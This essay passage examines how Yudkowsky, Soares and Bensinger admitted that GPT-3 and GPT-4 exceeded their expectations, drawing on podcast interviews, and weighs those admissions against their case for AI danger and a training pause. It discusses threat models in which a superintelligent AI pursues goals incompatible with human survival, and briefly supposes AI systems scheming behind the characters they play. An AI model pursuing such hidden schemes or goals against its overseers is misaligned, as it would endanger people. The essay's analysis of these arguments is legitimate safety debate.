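He hoped the technology would stop improving at this generation or the next, and that a ten-year "AI winter", a period of low funding and little progress, would follow. He thought its basic weakness was unreliability. It suited jobs where working 80% of the time was enough, but not jobs like driving that need 99.999%. The difference grows quickly when a job has many steps. If each of twenty steps succeeds independently with probability 0.8, the whole job succeeds with probability

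0.8^20 ≈ 0.01,

while at 0.99999 per step it succeeds more than 99.9% of the time.

But Yudkowsky did not predict that progress would stop. Investors were putting in so much money that he expected some of it to accomplish something, even if most was wasted. He said he did not think "this line of technology" would end the world, then added that maybe it would, "in like GPT-7". About timing, he said only that it could take three years or fifteen, and that he did not really see it taking fifty without some giant catastrophe for civilization first.

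When Adams asked what a good outcome would look like, Yudkowsky said it would look like him being wrong. He said he was certainly wrong about something, but it would have to be something that made alignment easier. He compared this to building the first rocket, where a mistake by the engineers would be unsurprising unless it made the rocket fly twice as high on half the fuel. By this standard, failing to foresee ChatGPT gave him no reason for hope, because that mistake was about how soon AI would do impressive things and did not make AI easier to control.

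The comparison fits engineering mistakes better than forecasting mistakes. A rocket has thousands of parts that must all work, so a random error usually does harm. A forecaster's errors can go either way, and someone who has been too pessimistic about one aspect of AI may have been too pessimistic about others. Much of the disagreement between Yudkowsky's critics and defenders is about whether his views on alignment are more like a blueprint or a forecast.

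### What he told Fridman

Lex Fridman released a podcast interview with Eliezer Yudkowsky on 30 March 2023 that began with GPT-4. Yudkowsky said that GPT-4 was smarter than he had thought this technology would get, and that he was worried about what the next model would be like. He did not know how OpenAI had built it, and he thought the company was right not to say. GPT-4 could play chess and write as if it were aware of itself, but nobody could look inside and tell how much of this was reasoning and how much was imitation.

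He then took back his belief that stacking more transformer layers would not lead all the way to AGI. GPT-4 had gone past the point where he expected that approach to reach its limit. He said he had been wrong about what happens when developers keep adding layers, and therefore didn't know what GPT-5 would be able to do.

GPT-4 showed that Yudkowsky had underestimated how far scaling would go. It could not refute his other claim, that scaling would stop somewhere short of AGI, because it was not clearly an AGI. But having just misjudged the limit, he no longer had grounds for confidence in that claim. He stopped believing that scaling would fall short of AGI, without coming to believe that it would be enough.

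Later, Fridman asked how anyone would recognise general intelligence in a machine. Yudkowsky said that borderline cases are always hard to judge when the change is gradual enough. He said some people saw a spark of general intelligence in GPT-4, while others said AGI was fifty years off, which he thought nobody could know. He said he was trying to anticipate what was coming so as not to be wrong in the same way again, and that GPT-5 might be more unmistakably general.

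Fridman wondered whether there might be a sudden change after which nobody could doubt that an AI was generally intelligent. Yudkowsky replied that he had been expecting more of that. He had thought researchers would make a series of separate discoveries comparable to the transformer, adding each to the last and seeing what the result could do, until a final discovery produced something that was clearly a general intelligence. Instead, OpenAI had probably used much the same design as GPT-3 with about twenty times as much computing power, and got something that might be just barely general, or general in some narrow way that people lacked words for. He said this was "not quite how I expected it to play out".

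This comes closer than anything else he told Fridman to bearing on the hypothesis that general intelligence has a core. If it has one, a system should look clearly different before and after acquiring it, but GPT-4 didn't look like a system at either stage. Perhaps GPT-4 lacked the core, and shallow skills go further than he had thought. Perhaps gradient descent had found a weak form of the core before any researcher discovered it. Or perhaps general intelligence has no core and comes in degrees at every level. Yudkowsky did not choose between these explanations in the interview and conceded only that he had expected more distinct steps on the way to general intelligence.

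Even this concession depends on guesses. He said "probably" about both the design and the amount of computing power, because OpenAI had published neither. If the company had made an important change to the design, GPT-4 might have been one of the separate discoveries he was expecting. If it had used far more than twenty times the computing power, the gain per unit of computing would be smaller than he supposed. In either case he would still have been wrong about how good the best model would be by March 2023, but he would have less reason to blame his view of scaling.

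Yudkowsky also told Fridman that Gwern had been "righter about this" than he had. For GPT-3, he had credited Dario Amodei. Crediting Gwern for GPT-4 makes sense because *The Scaling Hypothesis* argued after GPT-3 that larger networks would keep getting better, and GPT-4 tested that. Yudkowsky had read the same evidence about GPT-3 in 2021 and concluded that its generality was shallow, so he was admitting that Gwern had drawn the better conclusion from it.

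Yudkowsky also said he did not think GPT-4 was dangerous. But he warned that listeners should trust this opinion less than they might have a year earlier, because he based it on the same intuition about what such systems can do that had just led him to underestimate GPT-4.

This is a fair warning, but it has less force for a model already in use than for one that nobody has built. On Bankless, he had based his confidence in ChatGPT on how it behaved, specifically how little each new prompt added and where its predictions failed. Anyone could make the same observations about GPT-4 once it was public, but none existed for GPT-5, so he could only forecast.

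### What he told Patel

Patel released his interview in April, but he recorded it the day after *Time* published an article by Yudkowsky that called for a stop to further large AI training runs. The recording was therefore made at the end of March, around the day Fridman's episode appeared. Yudkowsky had little time to change his mind between the two interviews, so the differences between them are differences of wording or emphasis.

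Patel asked whether large language models could reach AGI. "I don't know," Yudkowsky said. He had not thought that "stack more layers" would do it, but GPT-4 went further than he had expected that method to go. He added that OpenAI might no longer be only stacking layers. Whatever the method, he had "expected further updates in the same direction" so that he would not keep being surprised the same way "like an idiot". He was no longer willing to say that GPT-6 would not end the world.

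In February he had doubted that this line of technology would end the world at all, with GPT-7 as the model that might prove him wrong. By the end of March the model he would not vouch for was GPT-6. For GPT-5 he gave something closer to a number, putting more than half his probability on its not ending the world. (OpenAI has since released GPT-5 and its successors, and the world is still here. That is the outcome he thought more likely for GPT-5, and for GPT-6 he had given no odds.)

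His remark about updates follows the rule Soares had used in 2021 for balancing surprises, but that rule is hard to apply. GPT-3 had already been better than Yudkowsky expected, and GPT-4 surprised him in the same direction. Either he had updated too little after GPT-3, or he had updated the right amount and the next surprise happened to go the same way. Two large surprises are too few to tell which, or to show how much he should have updated after GPT-4, and he did not say how much he had.

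Patel then asked if all this made Yudkowsky expect more gradual progress. Yudkowsky said he had, over time, come to expect "a bit more" that AI would stay near the human level for a while and that strange things would happen as a result. He said GPT-4 was already spending longer in a "weird, near-human space" than he had really been picturing. GPT-4 was two weeks old, so he presumably meant the whole line of GPT models.

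Yudkowsky thought this was, to some extent, a predictable sort of mistake. AI was always going to acquire its abilities in some order, but he found it much easier to picture a machine with all of them than one with only some, so he spent too little time picturing the partly able machines that had to come first. It is very hard to predict when each ability will arrive, and he had let that difficulty distract him from the period in which they would be arriving, which in retrospect he called a bias.

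The explanation fits well with both the remark about rap battles and the 2021 chat in which he could recall no predictions about what AI would be able to do before AGI. It describes a gap in what he imagined more than a false belief. Someone who has never thought about the middle of a process makes few identifiable errors about it, but also gets no credit when others' predictions about it come true.

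Some of his surprise concerned expectations he held long before GPT-4. He told Patel that in 2012 he would not have picked large language models as the way forward, and that they were more "uncannily semi-human" than he could justly have predicted with what he knew then. Because he said "justly", this is a claim about what the evidence supported at the time, and not necessarily an admission of a mistake. He did accept that he had been wrong about stacking layers, but that concerned what he believed after GPT-3, when he had far more evidence.

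He also said in this interview that things had taken longer than he thought. This remark and his surprise at GPT-4 concern different periods, though they seem to contradict each other, and readers who quote only one can make him look as if he had always erred in one direction. Roughly, he seems to have expected powerful AI too early when he was young, become more cautious after years of waiting, and then been surprised by the progress of one particular method. His surprise at GPT-4 therefore shows that transformers did more than he expected of them, not that AI on the whole had come sooner than he expected.

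Patel asked Yudkowsky several times how much the surprise had changed his views. Yudkowsky first said that his model of intelligence had changed "very little", but later he described a real change. He used to think that an intelligent machine would contain several specialised systems, each doing a job like that of the brain's visual cortex, and that people would have to build them. He said that developers had instead been able to simply add more layers, and that the method needing the least programming had succeeded first because humans are such bad programmers.

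These answers are compatible if "intelligence" means what a mind does, such as predicting the world and choosing actions that achieve its goals. Yudkowsky thought GPT-4 left his theory of intelligence in this sense unchanged, but he had given up a fairly specific picture of how engineers would build such a mind. "Very little" is still a misleading summary for anyone who had learned about AI from his earlier writing, which held that most of the work of building a mind would be understanding its parts.

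Yudkowsky thought the change made the situation "a lot more grim". As the program that people write gets simpler, more of what matters ends up in numbers that nobody understands. He said researchers had a much better idea of AlphaZero's goals than of a language model's. When Patel asked what would have made him more hopeful, he said much more powerful versions of the AI of 2001 would have been enormously better, because people then had some idea why a system gave the output it did.

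### How predicting text could produce so much

Yudkowsky did not treat GPT-4's abilities as a trick of imitation, though some people who heard the interviews thought he should have. They argued that a system trained only to copy what people write can approach human ability but never pass it, because copying produces nothing new. They concluded that GPT-4 gave him no reason to change his mind about where transformers would lead.

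He gave Patel an argument against this, and credited part of it to Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, who had made the point to Patel in an earlier interview. He argued that words come from something in the world. A network that predicts the next word of a person explaining a plan has to predict the planning, so it must contain some ability to plan. A writer may also think for an hour before writing a sentence, and that thinking often doesn't appear in the text. A network that predicts the sentence has to make up for that hour in the limited number of steps it gets for each word.

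Yudkowsky applied this to himself. A system that could predict him very accurately would have to follow him when he examined his own thinking or looked for ways to change the world. People usually play characters somewhat less intelligent than themselves, because acting takes some of their effort. If the same is true of an AI, one that could play him perfectly would have to be smarter than he is in some ways. He called this argument "not airtight logic".

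The argument's weak point is the word "accurately". A real network predicts imperfectly, and it can lower its average error a good deal by learning how plans usually sound without learning to plan. The argument describes what training pushes a model toward if it continues long enough, but doesn't show how close any particular model is to that point. Yudkowsky himself thought GPT-4 was not smart enough to pursue long, coherent schemes behind the characters it played, though he expected this to change as the characters got smarter.

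The argument explains why he took GPT-4's success as a warning about later models. If next-word prediction had a low limit, a better-than-expected model would mean only that the limit was a little higher than he had thought. But he didn't know the limit, so he could not say how much further the method would go.

### The surprise as a reason to stop

Yudkowsky wanted AI development to stop long before GPT-4. When the hosts of Bankless asked what he would do if he controlled AI research in the 2020s, he said he would shut down all the large clusters of GPUs, the chips used to train AI. He also told them that anyone who hoped for a political solution had not understood the technical problem, but about five weeks later he called for one in *Time*.

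He explained this change to Patel by saying he had assumed nobody outside his own circle would support a ban, until friends kept telling him that people outside the technology industry often thought AI companies maybe shouldn't be doing this. He still thought governments were very unlikely to agree, but it seemed foolish not to say what ought to be done. He did not give GPT-4 as the reason for the change, but he used his surprise at it to explain why the stop should come now and not a few models later.

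Patel had objected that existing systems were not dangerous, so a call to stop might seem like a false alarm and lead the public to ignore a later one. He suggested waiting for GPT-6, when the danger would be easier to see. Yudkowsky agreed that GPT-4 was not dangerous and said that nobody was claiming it was. But he thought that waiting required knowing in advance which model would be the last safe one. He said it had been "very hard to call the rate" at which these systems gained abilities as they grew, and he had just failed to do so with GPT-4.

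A simple calculation shows why a bad forecast can be a reason for caution. Suppose a forecaster expects the next model to have ability m, the dangerous level is d, and the forecaster's errors follow a bell curve with a typical size s. The chance that the model is dangerous is then

P = 1 − Φ((d − m)/s),

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x. If the danger lies three units above the forecast and s is one unit, P is about 0.1%. Now the forecaster learns that the last model came out better than predicted, so he raises m by one unit and also doubles s, because his errors are evidently larger than he thought. P rises to about 16%. Most of the increase comes from the larger s, since raising m alone would bring P only to about 2%.

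The numbers are invented, and Yudkowsky made no such calculation. He did not believe that GPT-5 would probably be dangerous, and the example shows that his argument does not depend on that belief. It depends on the claims that the method can reach a dangerous level of capability and that passing that level would be very harmful. Someone who doubts either claim will take his admission to mean only that GPT-4 turned out better than he expected.

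He made the same point on both Bankless and Patel's podcast with an image of nuclear weapons that spit out gold, and more of it the larger they are, until one is too large and sets fire to the atmosphere. Nobody can calculate how large is too large. In the Bankless version, the weapons are also made of laundry detergent, which anyone can buy. With real nuclear weapons, there was no reward for building each one a little bigger, and governments understood which steps led to nuclear war. He told Patel that people might still understand that a giant pile of GPUs is dangerous, but no one could tell them exactly how many it would take.

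His other reasons for not waiting depended less on forecasting. Even if GPT-5 turned out to be harmless, companies would by then have built GPT-4 and its improved versions into everything, which would make stopping harder politically and technically. He told Fridman much the same about putting GPT-5 into the economy. Training methods were also becoming more efficient, so a limit on computing power would slow progress without ending it. Stopping at GPT-5 instead of GPT-4 would leave less time before AI became dangerous, because this slower progress would start from a more capable model.

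Patel thought that building successive models might be the best way to learn how to control them. He said that Apollo engineers had learned from early failures, and that OpenAI had learned from GPT-3 what could go wrong with its successors. He also expected the methods that made one model behave well to work on the next. Yudkowsky disagreed with that last point in particular. He said that OpenAI had trained GPT-3 with human feedback, then made the system larger and smarter, and new kinds of failure appeared. The people responsible were "caught flat-footed" in full public view. He granted that researchers were learning, but moved one hand slowly to show their pace and the other quickly to show how fast AI's abilities were growing.

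Here Patel's argument is stronger than Yudkowsky allowed. Small steps are useful because people can study a weak system's unexpected failures while those failures do little harm. Yudkowsky needed to show that the steps were too large or the studying too slow. He measured neither, though he did offer some evidence that the studying was too slow. He said researchers who study the insides of networks were still working on models smaller than GPT-2, while OpenAI had moved on to GPT-4. The best-known thing they had found was where a network stores the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in France, which he thought would not have impressed an AI researcher in 1956.

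He therefore suggested stopping at GPT-4 and offering $100 billion in prizes for understanding it. He thought such results were easier to check than most alignment work, and that the money might attract talented young physicists. Once they had claimed the prizes, people could reconsider whether to build anything larger. He saw a risk even in this, because anyone who understood how GPT-4 worked might be able to rebuild it much smaller.

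Yudkowsky did not expect researchers to solve alignment during a pause of a few years. He wanted to use the time to make people smarter, in the hope that they could solve it. To help with this, he would have exempted from the pause AI that worked only on biology and had never trained on text from the internet. He told Patel that holding back AI for five years should be much more manageable than for fifteen. If, for illustration, better methods doubled what developers could get from the same chips every year, a training run at a fixed legal limit would match a run 32 times the size after five years, and one almost 33,000 times the size after fifteen. To hold AI at the level of GPT-4 for that long, governments would have to keep lowering the limit.

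## Which capabilities surprised them, and how precise the admissions were

In 2021 and 2023, MIRI's researchers said several times that AI had exceeded their expectations, but they seldom said what those expectations had been. To judge how much a speaker conceded in each admission, it helps to ask whether he named the belief he was correcting, whether he had written it down before the surprise, whether he named something AI could do that he had not expected, whether he said how large his error was, and whether he said what else he now saw differently.

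Whether a belief was written down matters because people remember their old beliefs badly. They can forget a belief that later embarrassed them, or remember an old hunch as firmer than it was. In a review of *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, a 2023 post by Matthew Barnett, one reader argued that someone who read Yudkowsky's early essays in 2024 knows what they say better than someone who read them in 2008. That seems right about the essays, though Yudkowsky may remember beliefs he never put in them.

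The table puts the five questions to eight statements. The last is a comment by Bensinger about how early AI became good at language.

| Statement | Names the earlier belief? | Written down beforehand? | Names a capability? | Gives the size of the error? | Says what else changed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares, 2021: expects rapid progress after balancing his surprises | No | No | No, though he lists what AI had learned to do | No | Partly: 85% for AGI by 2070, with no earlier figure |
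| Yudkowsky, group chat, September 2021: simple designs generalise | Yes: AI would need self-improvement or other "old tricks" | Yes, in 2008 | No | No | Yes: a period with AGI but no superintelligence is more plausible |
| Yudkowsky to Ngo, late 2021: GPT-3 as evidence of faster progress | Partly: the pace of AI and the depth its task needed | No | Partly: what GPT-3 did with text | No | No |
| Yudkowsky on Bankless, February 2023: did not foresee ChatGPT | Only by implication | No | Yes: chat, pictures, rap battles | No | Hardly: "weird things" may come before the end |
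| Yudkowsky to Fridman, March 2023: GPT-4 is "smarter than I thought" | No | No | No | No | Partly: he trusts his sense of what is safe less |
| Yudkowsky to Fridman, March 2023: wrong about stacking layers | Yes | Partly, in 2021 | No | No | Yes: he cannot say what GPT-5 will do |
| Yudkowsky to Patel, March 2023: a longer stay near human level | Partly: he had pictured a shorter one | Partly, in 2008 and 2021 | No | Only "a bit more" | Partly: he expects strange events on the way |
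| Bensinger, April 2023: language ability came early | Partly: he and Yudkowsky had not predicted it | Partly: a hint from 2010 | Yes: language | Only its place in the order | Partly: "some of our models", without saying which |

None of the three men quantified his error, and only two of the eight statements plainly name an ability. The earlier belief is best documented for the September 2021 chat, because Yudkowsky had publicly argued in 2008 for the view he was correcting.

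Few people speak precisely on a podcast, so it would be unfair to treat every "no" as evasion. But there are numbers for other people's surprise at the same technology. *Language models surprised us* describes a forecast about MATH, a test of competition mathematics problems. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, expected the best model of June 2022 to get about 13% right. They thought a score above 20% extremely unlikely, and the best model scored 50%. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, had expected even slower progress, and his impression was that most of his colleagues expected less than he did.

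MIRI's researchers were therefore among many people who were surprised. Unlike MIRI's error, the superforecasters' error is publicly recorded, at 37 percentage points.

### "Smarter than I thought"

Yudkowsky named no task when he told Fridman that GPT-4 was smarter than he had expected. The omission matters because in 2021 he had distinguished breadth from depth and credited GPT-3 only with breadth. If GPT-4's breadth surprised him, he could keep his view of intelligence, but if its depth did, then training on text alone was producing something he had thought it would not. He told Patel that GPT-4 was "a bit beyond in some ways" where he had expected the approach to end up. That suggests his error was modest and limited to some respects, but he didn't say which.

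Yudkowsky had a more definite standard for judging GPT-4 from his late 2021 conversation with Ngo. They had discussed how far gradient descent could go at science without producing much general intelligence, and Yudkowsky suspected that it would stop somewhere below the level of a "village idiot". Ngo called this a strong prediction. Ngo also thought that GPT-4, which did not yet exist, was more likely than GPT-3 to outdo such a person at talking about advanced science. In his admission to Fridman after GPT-4 came out, Yudkowsky did not say whether it had passed that level or, if it had, whether he attributed this to shallow learning or to real generality.

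Even this prediction would have been hard to score. Ngo asked Yudkowsky to imagine a later GPT that could debate an economics professor and hold a reasonable position. Yudkowsky replied that a system could do that with arguments it had read on the internet and still be unable to do science. So he had already allowed for a very articulate GPT, though he didn't say when to expect one. Good conversation alone could not have shown that his idea of shallow learning was wrong.

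The missing size matters as much as the missing task. Let E be GPT-4's performance, A the view Yudkowsky held beforehand and B some rival view. After seeing E, a careful observer should multiply the odds of B against A by

P(E | B) / P(E | A).

Suppose B gave GPT-4's performance a 60% chance. If Yudkowsky's view gave it 30%, the odds shift towards B by a factor of 2. If his view gave it 1%, they shift by a factor of 60. In both cases he could honestly say that GPT-4 was smarter than he thought. His surprise alone doesn't settle much, because a result that surprised nearly everyone favours only those who gave it a better chance than he did, so it matters that he named Gwern as someone who had been closer.

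### The retraction about stacking layers

In his other admission to Fridman, Yudkowsky was much clearer about his earlier belief, though he dated it only to "back in the day". Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017, so he can't have held a belief about stacking its layers for more than about six years. It is a different and much more recent belief than any in his 2008 essays.

The best written evidence from before 2023 is Yudkowsky's doubt, in the same conversation with Ngo, that a brain-sized GPT would equal a human. Such a model would have needed about 300,000 times GPT-3's computing power. Even if GPT-4 used twenty times as much as GPT-3, as he guessed when talking to Fridman, that was about 15,000 times too little to test his doubt.

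GPT-4 did refute his lower estimate of how far scaling would get, but that estimate is much harder to find in writing. Apart from the remark about village idiots, which was about science, he seems to have left no record of where he thought the limit lay. Readers have to take his word that he had expected less. They have little reason to doubt him, since the admission was unflattering, but it doesn't show how far below GPT-4 he had put the limit.

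People also overstated the retraction when repeating it. In a forum discussion, one commenter wrote that Yudkowsky had thought neural networks wouldn't work and had said so on Fridman's podcast. Gwern asked for the quotation and asked which kind of neural network Yudkowsky had meant. Gwern read the transcript as saying that Yudkowsky had doubted deep learning would get from early successes such as AlphaGo all the way to AGI. That doubt was compatible with thinking that some kind of neural network would one day work and be unsafe. The commenter accepted the point and added Yudkowsky's words to the post.

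Gwern still thought Yudkowsky had been wrong. He attributed his better judgement to following the deep learning literature more closely and collecting examples of what scale could do. He denied having any special immunity to groupthink. On this account, Yudkowsky could have avoided the mistake with evidence that was already public.

### Bensinger on language and science

In a comment he later dated to April 2023, Bensinger wrote that he and Yudkowsky had not predicted that AI would reach the language ability of GPT-3 or GPT-4 "so early (e.g., before it can match humans in general science ability)". He called this an update to some of their models of AI.

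He then limited the concession. He told people who thought MIRI's case for danger had depended on AI being bad at language that MIRI had been saying the opposite for more than fifteen years. He argued that anyone who concludes from GPT-4 that alignment is easy needs to show that MIRI once blamed much of the difficulty on poor language ability. If Yudkowsky or Soares had believed that, he said, it should be easy to find one of them saying so in twenty years. He granted that one of MIRI's old examples, about a wish-granting machine, did assume a machine that was bad at language. He didn't think the argument needed this assumption, because a machine that talked well would still need the right goals.

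The admission is more useful than "smarter than I thought" because it compares one specific ability with another. Someone could get the order of milestones right even if they guessed the year of every one wrongly. But "didn't predict" is weaker than "predicted otherwise", since a person with no opinion about when AI would learn language also didn't predict GPT-3. Bensinger says that he and Yudkowsky updated, so they probably had at least a loose expectation that language would come later.

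Barnett guesses that people at MIRI expected AI to understand language only shortly before AGI, too late for anyone to use that ability in solving alignment. As evidence, he cites a 2010 exchange in which another writer said that controlling the Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English", and Yudkowsky replied that this was well said and he would try to remember it.

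The context makes this weaker evidence than it looks. The other writer said that computer chess took a few decades to get from playing legal moves to beating grandmasters, and doubted that AI would take as long to get from understanding English to controlling the Earth. Bensinger was willing to call the prediction false. Another commenter disagreed, because a few decades had not yet passed. The exchange does show that in 2010 Yudkowsky liked the idea that a machine that understood English would need little further development. It contains nothing about whether AI would be able to do science before or after it understood English.

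Yudkowsky came closer in his talk with Ngo, where he said it would be "quite weird" to spend a long time with AGIs that held humanlike conversations and were ambitious enough to run their own corporations, but were still not much good at science. Bensinger later said that this order of capabilities had surprised them. But Yudkowsky wrote the remark after GPT-3, when part of the surprise had already happened, and the machines he described could do much more than GPT-4.

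"Language first, science later" also oversimplifies the order, because some technical reasoning came early. *Language models surprised us* reports that by June 2022 the best model did much better on the MATH problems than most people would. These are competition mathematics problems, which test technical reasoning but cover only a small part of general science ability.

### Four kinds of surprise

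Besides the order in which AI develops language and scientific abilities, the admissions concern how simple the successful designs were, how quickly scaling improved them, and how long AI has stayed near the human level. A reader who treats these as a single admission can easily draw the wrong conclusion.

The surprise that such a simple design worked is the best documented, because Yudkowsky's 2008 writings gave so much weight to insight. He expressed it in the 2021 chat and again when he told Patel that he no longer expected engineers to build a mind from specialised parts. Both statements are about how AI is built rather than what it can do. Someone could have predicted GPT-4's exam results correctly and still have been surprised that such a simple design produced them.

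Surprise at the speed of scaling means surprise that added computing power produced more ability than expected. Yudkowsky expressed it in the 2021 chat and, more weakly, to Ngo. The remark "smarter than I thought" probably belongs here too. Soares's remark about balancing surprises fits best here, although he was talking about AI progress in general. The retraction about stacking layers was an admission that an existing design went further than expected without a new idea, so it concerns both speed and simplicity.

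The surprise about a long stay near human level seems to pull against the one about speed. If AI improves faster than expected, it should pass through the human range sooner. Yudkowsky's own explanation to Patel, that abilities arrive one at a time, removes most of the conflict. Let t₁ be the date when the first important ability comes near human level and t₂ the date when the last one does. If each ability then takes a time c to pass through the human range, the near-human period lasts

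T = (t₂ − t₁) + c.

Suppose someone expects the abilities to arrive within a year of each other and to take a year each to pass through the near-human range, so that T is two years. If they instead arrive five years apart and take six months each, T is five and a half years, even though every ability moved twice as fast. Faster scaling would normally bring the arrival dates closer together too, so this can happen only if some abilities are much harder for AI than others, for example if language arrives well before science. Bensinger's surprise about order and Yudkowsky's about the near-human period may therefore be largely the same surprise, and counting them as two errors would exaggerate the total.

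Yudkowsky had already made a small correction of this kind in 2021. He told Ngo that the distance from village idiot to Einstein was "a little broader" than he used to think. He revised his view because DeepMind's Go programs took a couple of years to get from professional level to beating the world, even once the company had a method that scaled. He still thought AI was crossing such ranges faster over time, since Go had taken less time than chess. This is one of his most precise admissions, because he named the old belief, the evidence against it, the rough size of the change and the part of his view he was keeping. But the evidence came from a board game rather than a language model.

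### The missing list, and Soares on GPT-4

None of Yudkowsky, Soares or Bensinger seems to have published a dated list of forecasts that language models proved wrong. Yudkowsky could hardly have compiled a long one, since he told Ngo he could not recall making such predictions. MIRI's people also shared much of their thinking only in conversation, and people on their side of the argument have wished for a searchable archive of those talks. Without one, critics rely on scattered remarks like the one from 2010, and MIRI's people often answer from memory.

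The evidence is most limited for Soares. Bensinger wrote that "Eliezer and I" had failed to predict early language ability, so his comment is neither an admission by Soares nor evidence that Soares had predicted it. Soares's own comments on language models around 2023 were mostly about human values. For example, he recalled predicting that ethical questions would be no harder for them than other questions.

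In a passage that Barnett quotes, Soares also agreed that language models are not subject to one possible argument for danger, that an AI might find humanity completely foreign because it had grown from a mathematically simple "seed" with very little exposure to people. He added that he didn't particularly remember anyone making that argument. He was conceding a point about where language models come from, and did not say there whether GPT-4 was more capable than he had expected. His 2021 remark about balancing surprises, made more than a year before GPT-4 came out, is still the best guide to his expectations about AI's general ability.

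## The view that MIRI was wrong about timing and method but not about danger

Yudkowsky and Gwern both accept that MIRI misjudged when powerful AI would arrive and what kind of program it would be, but they deny that these errors make such an AI any safer. They think the danger comes from building a machine much smarter than people while nobody knows how to choose its goals, regardless of when it is built or how it is designed.

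### Opacity and timing

Gwern made this defence in a 2023 forum comment, writing that Yudkowsky had never denied that neural networks could work. His main objection was that nobody could see what they were doing, which would make them extremely hard to trust with power over humanity. Gwern thought this still held, and quoted Neel Nanda, who had overseen much of the research into how networks work internally, as saying that researchers did not know what the networks do. Yudkowsky got the timing wrong, as did Gwern and nearly everyone else on LessWrong who had looked at the subject.

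Gwern recalled that neural networks were astonishingly unimpressive in 2008. Even Jürgen Schmidhuber, who promoted his lab's work as loudly as anyone, had little better to show than winning a contest to read handwritten digits. Gwern was interested in networks anyway, because human brains are neural networks and so some network must be capable of general intelligence. But that argument doesn't establish when such a network would be built, and the digit-reading results gave little reason to expect one soon.

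Gwern's one exception was Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, who had long expected AI to reach human level in the mid-2020s. Even Legg was right partly for the wrong reasons. He based his forecast on growing computing power, but also on the expectation that researchers would piece together discoveries about the brain into a mind. Today's leading networks owe very little to neuroscience.

Another reader thought more evidence had been available. In a 2007 lecture at Google, Geoffrey Hinton described a network that compressed images of handwritten digits into a few dozen numbers and then rebuilt the images from them. It learned from unlabelled images, so it could use far more data than earlier methods. GPT-3 later learned from unlabelled text in a broadly similar way. Hinton's work was public, but predicting GPT-3 from it would have taken unusual confidence.

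Gwern's account of the old objection fits MIRI's statements of 2018 better than Yudkowsky's of 2008, when he called networks "more analyzable" than logic programs. It also omits Yudkowsky's scorn for people who built a network a bit like a brain and expected it to think. He called this "science by voodoo doll" in another old essay, which Quintin Pope, an AI researcher far more optimistic than Yudkowsky, quotes in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023). Yudkowsky's logical point was sound, since two things that share one property need not share another. But the reasoning he mocked is uncomfortably close to the reasoning that kept Gwern interested. Besides guessing a date badly, Yudkowsky gave his readers a reason to stop watching the method that worked.

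### The people who did better

When Patel asked about his record, Yudkowsky said he thought he had done okay compared with the rest of the world, that Gwern had done better, and that Legg arguably had too. Neither Gwern nor Legg says that we are safe, though better forecasters should be less worried if fear of AI came from forecasting it badly.

Gwern in particular rejects much of MIRI's old view of how to build a mind, but he still worries about the danger. In an August 2024 interview with Patel, he described intelligence as a search over many small programs, and progress in deep learning as the result of computing power, data and trial and error. He treated GPT-3 as the decisive public evidence for this view. On this view, progress depends little on the few deep insights that Yudkowsky was waiting for in 2008.

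Two people are a small sample, though, and a critic could choose others. Patel brought up Ilya Sutskever, who had anticipated the success of scaling, as an example of people with good records who were less sure of disaster. Yudkowsky said he wouldn't turn down a debate with Sutskever, and admitted that he "did specialize in doom rather than LLMs" (large language models). Yudkowsky had also credited Dario Amodei with something like an advance prediction of GPT-3, but by Gwern's account, Amodei seemed to think in 2013 that neural networks would have no particular goals, or that aligning them would be easy if they did. Gwern thinks this view has aged badly, but Amodei's case shows that a person could be right about scaling and hopeful about safety.

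Yudkowsky also gave Patel a reason not to rely on this comparison at all. He imagined a genius with a theory that correctly predicted every property of GPT-5, and asked what it would have to do with predicting alignment. If the answer is "not much", neither Gwern's agreement nor Yudkowsky's failure to foresee GPT-4 changes the case for danger much.

### Predicting the end without the path

Patel was bothered that Yudkowsky's theory seemed to predict the end of humanity and nothing before it. He compared this to an economist predicting that civilisation will collapse within ten years without being able to predict anything that will happen on the way. Yudkowsky agreed that earlier predictions would be nice to have, but said the end state was easier to predict than the "strange complicated winding paths that lead there". Someone playing against AlphaGo, for example, can be sure of losing without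 being able to predict any of the moves.

Yudkowsky also compared his theory with natural selection, which explains an animal's organs very well once biologists have seen them but could hardly have predicted them. Newton's theory of gravity let astronomers find Neptune, and people in Darwin's time asked what comparable discovery his theory had made possible. Yudkowsky said everyone was in the same position with the GPT models, since he knew of nobody who had predicted their abilities from the loss.

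None of this yet explains why the end should be a bad one. For that, Yudkowsky used a lottery. A person who knows nothing about lotteries might say that a ticket either wins or loses, so the chance is one half. The mistake is to spread ignorance evenly over the wrong list. Spread over N tickets, one of which wins, it gives

P(win) = 1/N.

Yudkowsky thinks that people who put the odds of a good future with AI at 50–50 make the same mistake. In his view, a machine could end up with any of a vast number of goals, and nearly all of them would be best fulfilled in a world without humans. He therefore described his forecast as what remains after he refutes other people's narrow theories, and denied having a precise theory that predicts doom specifically.

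The lottery comparison leaves out that we know a lottery's odds because people built the machine to draw numbers evenly. Patel pointed out that training an AI is not an even draw from all possible goals, because developers choose the text and the behaviour they reward. Yudkowsky answered that humans came out very different from what evolution selected them for. He said only aliens who had watched 10,000 planets try this would know the range of results that training tends to give.

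That is a good answer to anyone who is sure that training will produce a friendly machine, but it is also a problem for Yudkowsky. If nobody knows the range of possible results, he cannot know that friendly ones are rare. His only example is human evolution, and he and Patel could not agree about it. Patel observed that most people still want children. Yudkowsky replied that nobody has yet offered them healthier, happier children with no DNA, and that he expected many to accept such an offer.

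A forecaster can be wrong about the path AI takes and still be right about where it ends, but the mistakes are no evidence for the conclusion. AlphaGo's opponent is confident of losing because AlphaGo has won so many games. Yudkowsky claimed one success for what he called the grand theory. He began working on the problem in 2001 because he thought it would predictably become an emergency, when almost nobody else did. He deserves credit for that. So far, however, events have confirmed only that AI would matter enormously, which Hanson also believed.

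### The Wright Flyer

Yudkowsky told Fridman that GPT-4 had changed his view of which methods can do the work of intelligence, but not his view of what intelligence is. He compared this to watching the Wright brothers' first powered aeroplane take off, after which someone might have to change his mind about which machines can fly, but not about what flight is.

He gave Patel a better idea of what this unchanged theory contains. Patel had asked for something like the program code of intelligence, and Yudkowsky offered AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal reasoner. AIXI considers every program that could be producing what it observes. A program ℓ bits long starts with the weight

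2^(−ℓ),

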